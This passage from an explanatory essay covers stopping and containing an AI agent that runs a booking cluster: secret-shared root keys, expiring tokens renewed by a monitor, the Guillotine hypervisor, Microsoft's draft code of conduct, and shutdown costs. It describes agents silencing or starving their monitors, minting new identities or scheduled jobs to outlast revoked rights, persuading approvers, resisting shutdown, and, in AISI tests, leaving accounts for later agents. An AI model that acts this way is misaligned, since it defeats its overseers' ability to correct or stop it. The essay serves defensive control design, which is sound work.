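A root key signs the certificates or tokens that give other accounts their rights. An agent that can use the root key can issue itself a new identity after an operator withdraws the old one. Giving the key to one employee keeps it from the agent, but that employee might be unreachable, dishonest or persuaded by the agent.

Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key so that a chosen number of people can rebuild it while any smaller group learns nothing about it. In the toy example below, any two of three people can rebuild the key, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 11.

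1. The key is 7. The company picks a random number, 3, and forms the rule f(x) = 7 + 3x.
2. The three people receive f(1), f(2) and f(3), which are 10, 2 and 5.
3. The first two subtract their numbers. The result is 2 − 10 = −8, which is equivalent to 3, so they have recovered the random number.
4. They subtract it from the first person's share, and 10 − 3 gives the key, 7.

The first person alone knows only that the key and the random number add up to 10, and every possible key fits that. Real systems use far larger numbers, and they add terms to the rule if they require more people.

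The weak point is the machine where people combine their shares, because whoever controls it can copy the key. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device, avoids this by keeping the key inside and using it only after enough people have approved. As with two-person approval, the agent must have no way to create or impersonate an approver.

Backups need similar protection. The company can store them under a separate account that blocks deletion before a fixed date, and it should keep them for longer than a problem might go unnoticed. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents about seven months after it happened. A company that took that long to notice damage, but kept only one month of backups, might find the damage in every copy. The company should also check the agent's own notes before a replacement agent loads them, or the replacement may repeat whatever caused the problem.

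### Rights that lapse

An outside server that checks for the monitor's signed replies can reveal that the agent has silenced it, but somebody still has to withdraw the agent's rights. The company can make this automatic by giving the agent rights that lapse unless something renews them:

1. An issuer outside the agent's control gives the agent a token that expires after 35 seconds.
2. Every 10 seconds, the monitor checks the agent's recent actions. If it finds nothing wrong, it sends a signed renewal.
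3. Each service checks that the token is still valid before it carries out a request.
4. If the renewals stop, the services start refusing the agent's requests when the token expires.

An agent that deprives the monitor of processor time, or switches off the monitor's machine, loses its own rights within 35 seconds. The company therefore only has to ensure that the agent can't act for long without the monitor. It no longer has to guarantee that the monitor runs, which may be impossible on hardware the agent manages.

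Token expiry also has fewer dependencies than an order to withdraw rights, which has to reach every service over a working network. Expiry needs a correct clock at each service and an issuer that the agent can't imitate. The agent must not control those clocks, because setting one back would keep the token valid for longer.

Software can still do a lot in thirty-five seconds, and expiry doesn't undo what the agent has already done. The agent could also use its rights to create something that outlasts them, such as a new account or a scheduled job. Accounts it creates for its own use should expire with its token, much as AgentKernel's cards for sub-agents expire no later than the parent's. The booking service has to keep running, so its programs need accounts the agent can't use to regain control.

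### The price of false alarms

Renewals also fail by accident. Suppose the network loses each one independently with probability 1%, and the next successful renewal restores the agent's rights.

| Token lifetime | Renewals that must fail in a row | Expected false lapses |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 2 | About 6 a week |
| 35 seconds | 3 | About 3 a year |
| 45 seconds | 4 | About 1 in 30 years |

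Twenty extra seconds nearly eliminate the false lapses in this calculation, but real failures tend to happen in groups. If a network switch breaks and takes five minutes to replace, about thirty renewals fail in a row, and the agent loses its rights just when the cluster needs repair. The company could run several monitors on separate networks and accept a renewal from any of them. An agent would then have to block renewals from every monitor to cause a lapse, but it could keep its rights by getting a single monitor to renew them wrongly.

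The monitor's misjudgements can cause more false alarms than network problems do. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day and one in a million is seriously harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly objects to 0.1% of the harmless ones will raise about ten false alarms a day and one true alarm every hundred days, or roughly a thousand false alarms for each true one. Staff will be tempted to renew the rights without investigating, or to make the tokens last a week.

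In doubtful cases, a milder response is less disruptive than stopping the agent completely. For example, an alarm could suspend only the agent's right to change permissions or delete data, and let it keep restarting failed programs while a person investigates.

### Guillotine

Guillotine, a design by Mickens and colleagues, combines several of these methods and includes a verified hypervisor as one of its layers. It is intended for a model that might try to escape, study its own confinement or improve itself without limit. The paper reports no implementation or measurements.

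An ordinary hypervisor runs on the same processor cores as the systems it controls. Guillotine has separate model cores and hypervisor cores, each with its own memory, and the model cores have no physical connection to the hypervisor's memory. A hypervisor core can pause a model core, read and change its memory, run it one instruction at a time, clear its caches or turn it off. It can also lock the memory that holds runnable code, so the model can't add new code to itself.

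With this separation, the model and the hypervisor never compete for processor time, which largely removes the problem that made the monitor's 5 milliseconds delicate. The hypervisor also needs no complex scheduler. The model can still interrupt a hypervisor core by requesting a device, and a flood of requests could keep that core from doing anything else, so a hardware filter limits their rate.

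The model reaches devices only through ports, which are capabilities for particular devices. To use one, the model writes a request into a shared area of memory and signals a hypervisor core. If the request is reasonable, the hypervisor operates the device itself and puts the result in the shared area, so it can log everything that goes in or out. Even the graphics processors that do most of a model's computation are behind ports. This could slow the model considerably, and Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make models more expensive to run.

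Before loading a model, a control console uses attestation to check the hardware and the hypervisor. People also inspect the machines, partly to check that the model hasn't persuaded a technician to install something extra. A Guillotine hypervisor identifies itself as one when it contacts another computer. It refuses connections from other Guillotine hypervisors so that models can't work together to improve themselves, but this rule would also obstruct ordinary teams of agents.

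The console can place the model at one of six isolation levels:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| Standard | The model works normally through its ports |
| Probation | The hypervisor restricts some inputs or outputs, or records more |
| Severed | The model loses all its ports, but its cores stay on so that people can examine its memory |
| Offline | All cores lose power, and machinery disconnects the network and power cables |
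| Decapitation | As offline, but with damage to the cables, so people have to replace them |
| Immolation | Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the hardware and its surroundings |

"Severed" is probably the most useful level for an investigation, because turning off the power erases the model's working memory.

Seven administrators run the console. At least three must agree to move the model to a stricter level and at least five to a looser one, and a hardware security module enforces the five-vote requirement. If the model wins over four administrators, they can't loosen its confinement, and the other three can still tighten it. If it wins over a fifth, those five can loosen its confinement and the remaining two can't tighten it. The rule protects less well against excessive caution or sabotage, because any three administrators can choose any stricter level, and the paper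 makes no exception for immolation.

The software can also change the level without a vote, but only to a stricter one. If the hypervisor fails an internal check, it restarts into offline mode. The console and the hypervisor cores exchange regular signals called heartbeats, and the system goes offline if either side stops receiving them. As with lapsing rights, the model loses its ability to act when contact is lost, so a broken console would shut down a model that had done nothing wrong.

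A detector decides what counts as misbehaviour. It might screen the model's inputs and outputs, or examine the model's internal computation and interrupt it. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as a black box but include it in the trusted computing base. If the detector misses misbehaviour, the model keeps running at the standard level until an administrator notices.

Guillotine cannot constrain a model that runs on other hardware, so its last layer of protection is regulation. Mickens and colleagues want regulators to require a Guillotine-style hypervisor for models that pose systemic risks. Regulators could inspect source code, request attestation from a running system, and visit sites as inspectors do under nuclear weapons treaties. To encourage compliance, the law could reduce a company's liability for harm caused by its model if the company had followed best practice.

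For the booking cluster, Guillotine would provide a strong way to stop the model, but it would meet only part of the company's needs. The agent's power comes from controlling other machines through a network port. A request to switch off the monitor's machine would look like ordinary traffic unless the detector could interpret it. Closing the port would block further commands, but programs the agent had already started would keep running. The company would still have to protect the log, the keys and the backups itself.

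### Accepting shutdown and imposing it

In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models. *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the code's overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI, and that models must not try to evade oversight. The draft also bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *2026年9月AI巨头呼吁为前沿AI发展减速 微软发布《Humanist AI Code of Conduct》* (Huxiu, 2026) adds that people must be able to interrupt, shut down or correct a model at any time, and that a model may not widen its own task. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, but planned to publish a revision towards the end of 2026 and use it for models from 2027.

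A model could follow this code perfectly and still be impossible to stop, for example because the operator's login has failed. Someone who controls the power supply can also stop a model that would resist. Whether a model accepts shutdown and whether people can impose it therefore need different tests. Researchers test the first by telling the model to stop and watching what it does. They test the second by cutting the agent off without telling it and checking that its requests stop.

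In a post on 10 October 2026, Nadella asked for the ability to impose shutdown. Constantin reports that Nadella compared it to an emergency brake that would let an authorised person pause or shut down a model mid-task. Nadella says companies need to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He wants them to treat models as insiders who might make mistakes or come under an attacker's control, and to keep access controls outside the model.

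Microsoft has a commercial interest in this argument. Huxiu suggests that Microsoft wants to supply the permissions, logs and isolation that businesses will need before they give agents access to their systems. The principle is still sound, but a customer who buys the model, the cloud and the stop control from one supplier should check whether a single account can administer all three.

Training a model to accept shutdown is still worthwhile. A cooperative agent can finish or undo a half-complete change before it stops, whereas cutting its power might leave a customer's booking paid for but not recorded. The stop control is for when the agent can't or won't cooperate.

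Nadella's brake needs one authorised person, while Guillotine needs three votes. If each of seven administrators had an even chance of answering within five minutes at night, there would be only a 77% chance of at least three answering in that time. One person can act faster but is easier to deceive. A sensible compromise would let one person pause the agent but require several to restart it or to destroy anything.

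### Approval without understanding

A common objection to human control is that people approve things they don't understand. Adding approvers helps less if they all rely on the same explanation. Suppose each of Guillotine's seven administrators has a 30% chance of wrongly agreeing to loosen the model's confinement. If they judge independently, the chance that at least five wrongly agree is about 3%. If they all rely on one summary written by the agent that misleads either all of them or none, the chance is 30%.

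The objection is much weaker against stopping an agent. An operator can reasonably pause an agent because its behaviour is hard to understand, then investigate. Restarting it or giving it more rights requires understanding that behaviour, so reviewers should spend most of their time on those decisions and get their information from the external log.

### An agent with no single switch

The booking agent's model might run at one company, its harness in another company's cloud, and its sub-agents somewhere else. Nobody would then have a single switch to stop the whole agent, and disconnecting Guillotine's cables and power lines would cut off only one site.

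The company can protect its own cluster without such a switch, because it controls which credentials its services accept. Expiring credentials also work across providers, since each provider can enforce expiry on its own. But the agent keeps some access until its longest-lived token expires. If tokens last one minute in the cluster and twelve hours at a payment service, an agent that the company cuts off at noon might still be able to move money until midnight.

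Refusing the agent's credentials doesn't protect anyone else. The agent could continue elsewhere under other identities, and in AISI's tests one agent left accounts in public that later agents found and used. The model's provider can stop answering the agent's requests, but if the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, there may be no provider to cut it off. For that kind of agent the objection holds, and the best protection is to prevent it from obtaining outside accounts and computing power.

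### When stopping does harm

Customers rely on the booking service, so stopping its administrator has a price even when the alarm is real. An operator who wants to minimise expected losses should stop the agent if:

p × H > C

Here p is the probability that the agent is doing serious harm, H is the harm that stopping it would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. If H is $5 million and C is $20,000, the operator should stop the agent once p reaches 0.4%. If C is $500,000, the threshold rises to 10%, and the operator has to wait for much stronger evidence while any harm continues.

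Making the agent easy to stop without much disruption is therefore also a security measure. The booking programs should keep running with their last settings when the agent disappears, and simple software that needs little supervision can restart any that fail. Nadella's principles include a related rule that no important outcome should depend on a single model. Hospital operators need this separation between agent and programs even more, because an outage could injure patients. They also need a restricted mode between normal operation and a complete stop.

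Stopping the agent tends to become more disruptive over time, even though no one decides that it should. Staff forget how to do the agent's work, other systems come to depend on its quick repairs, and the people who could run the cluster by hand leave. The company can track this by running the cluster without the agent for a planned afternoon each month. Staff could then practise the work and test the stop control, the expiring tokens and the backups while the agent will still help fix any problems.
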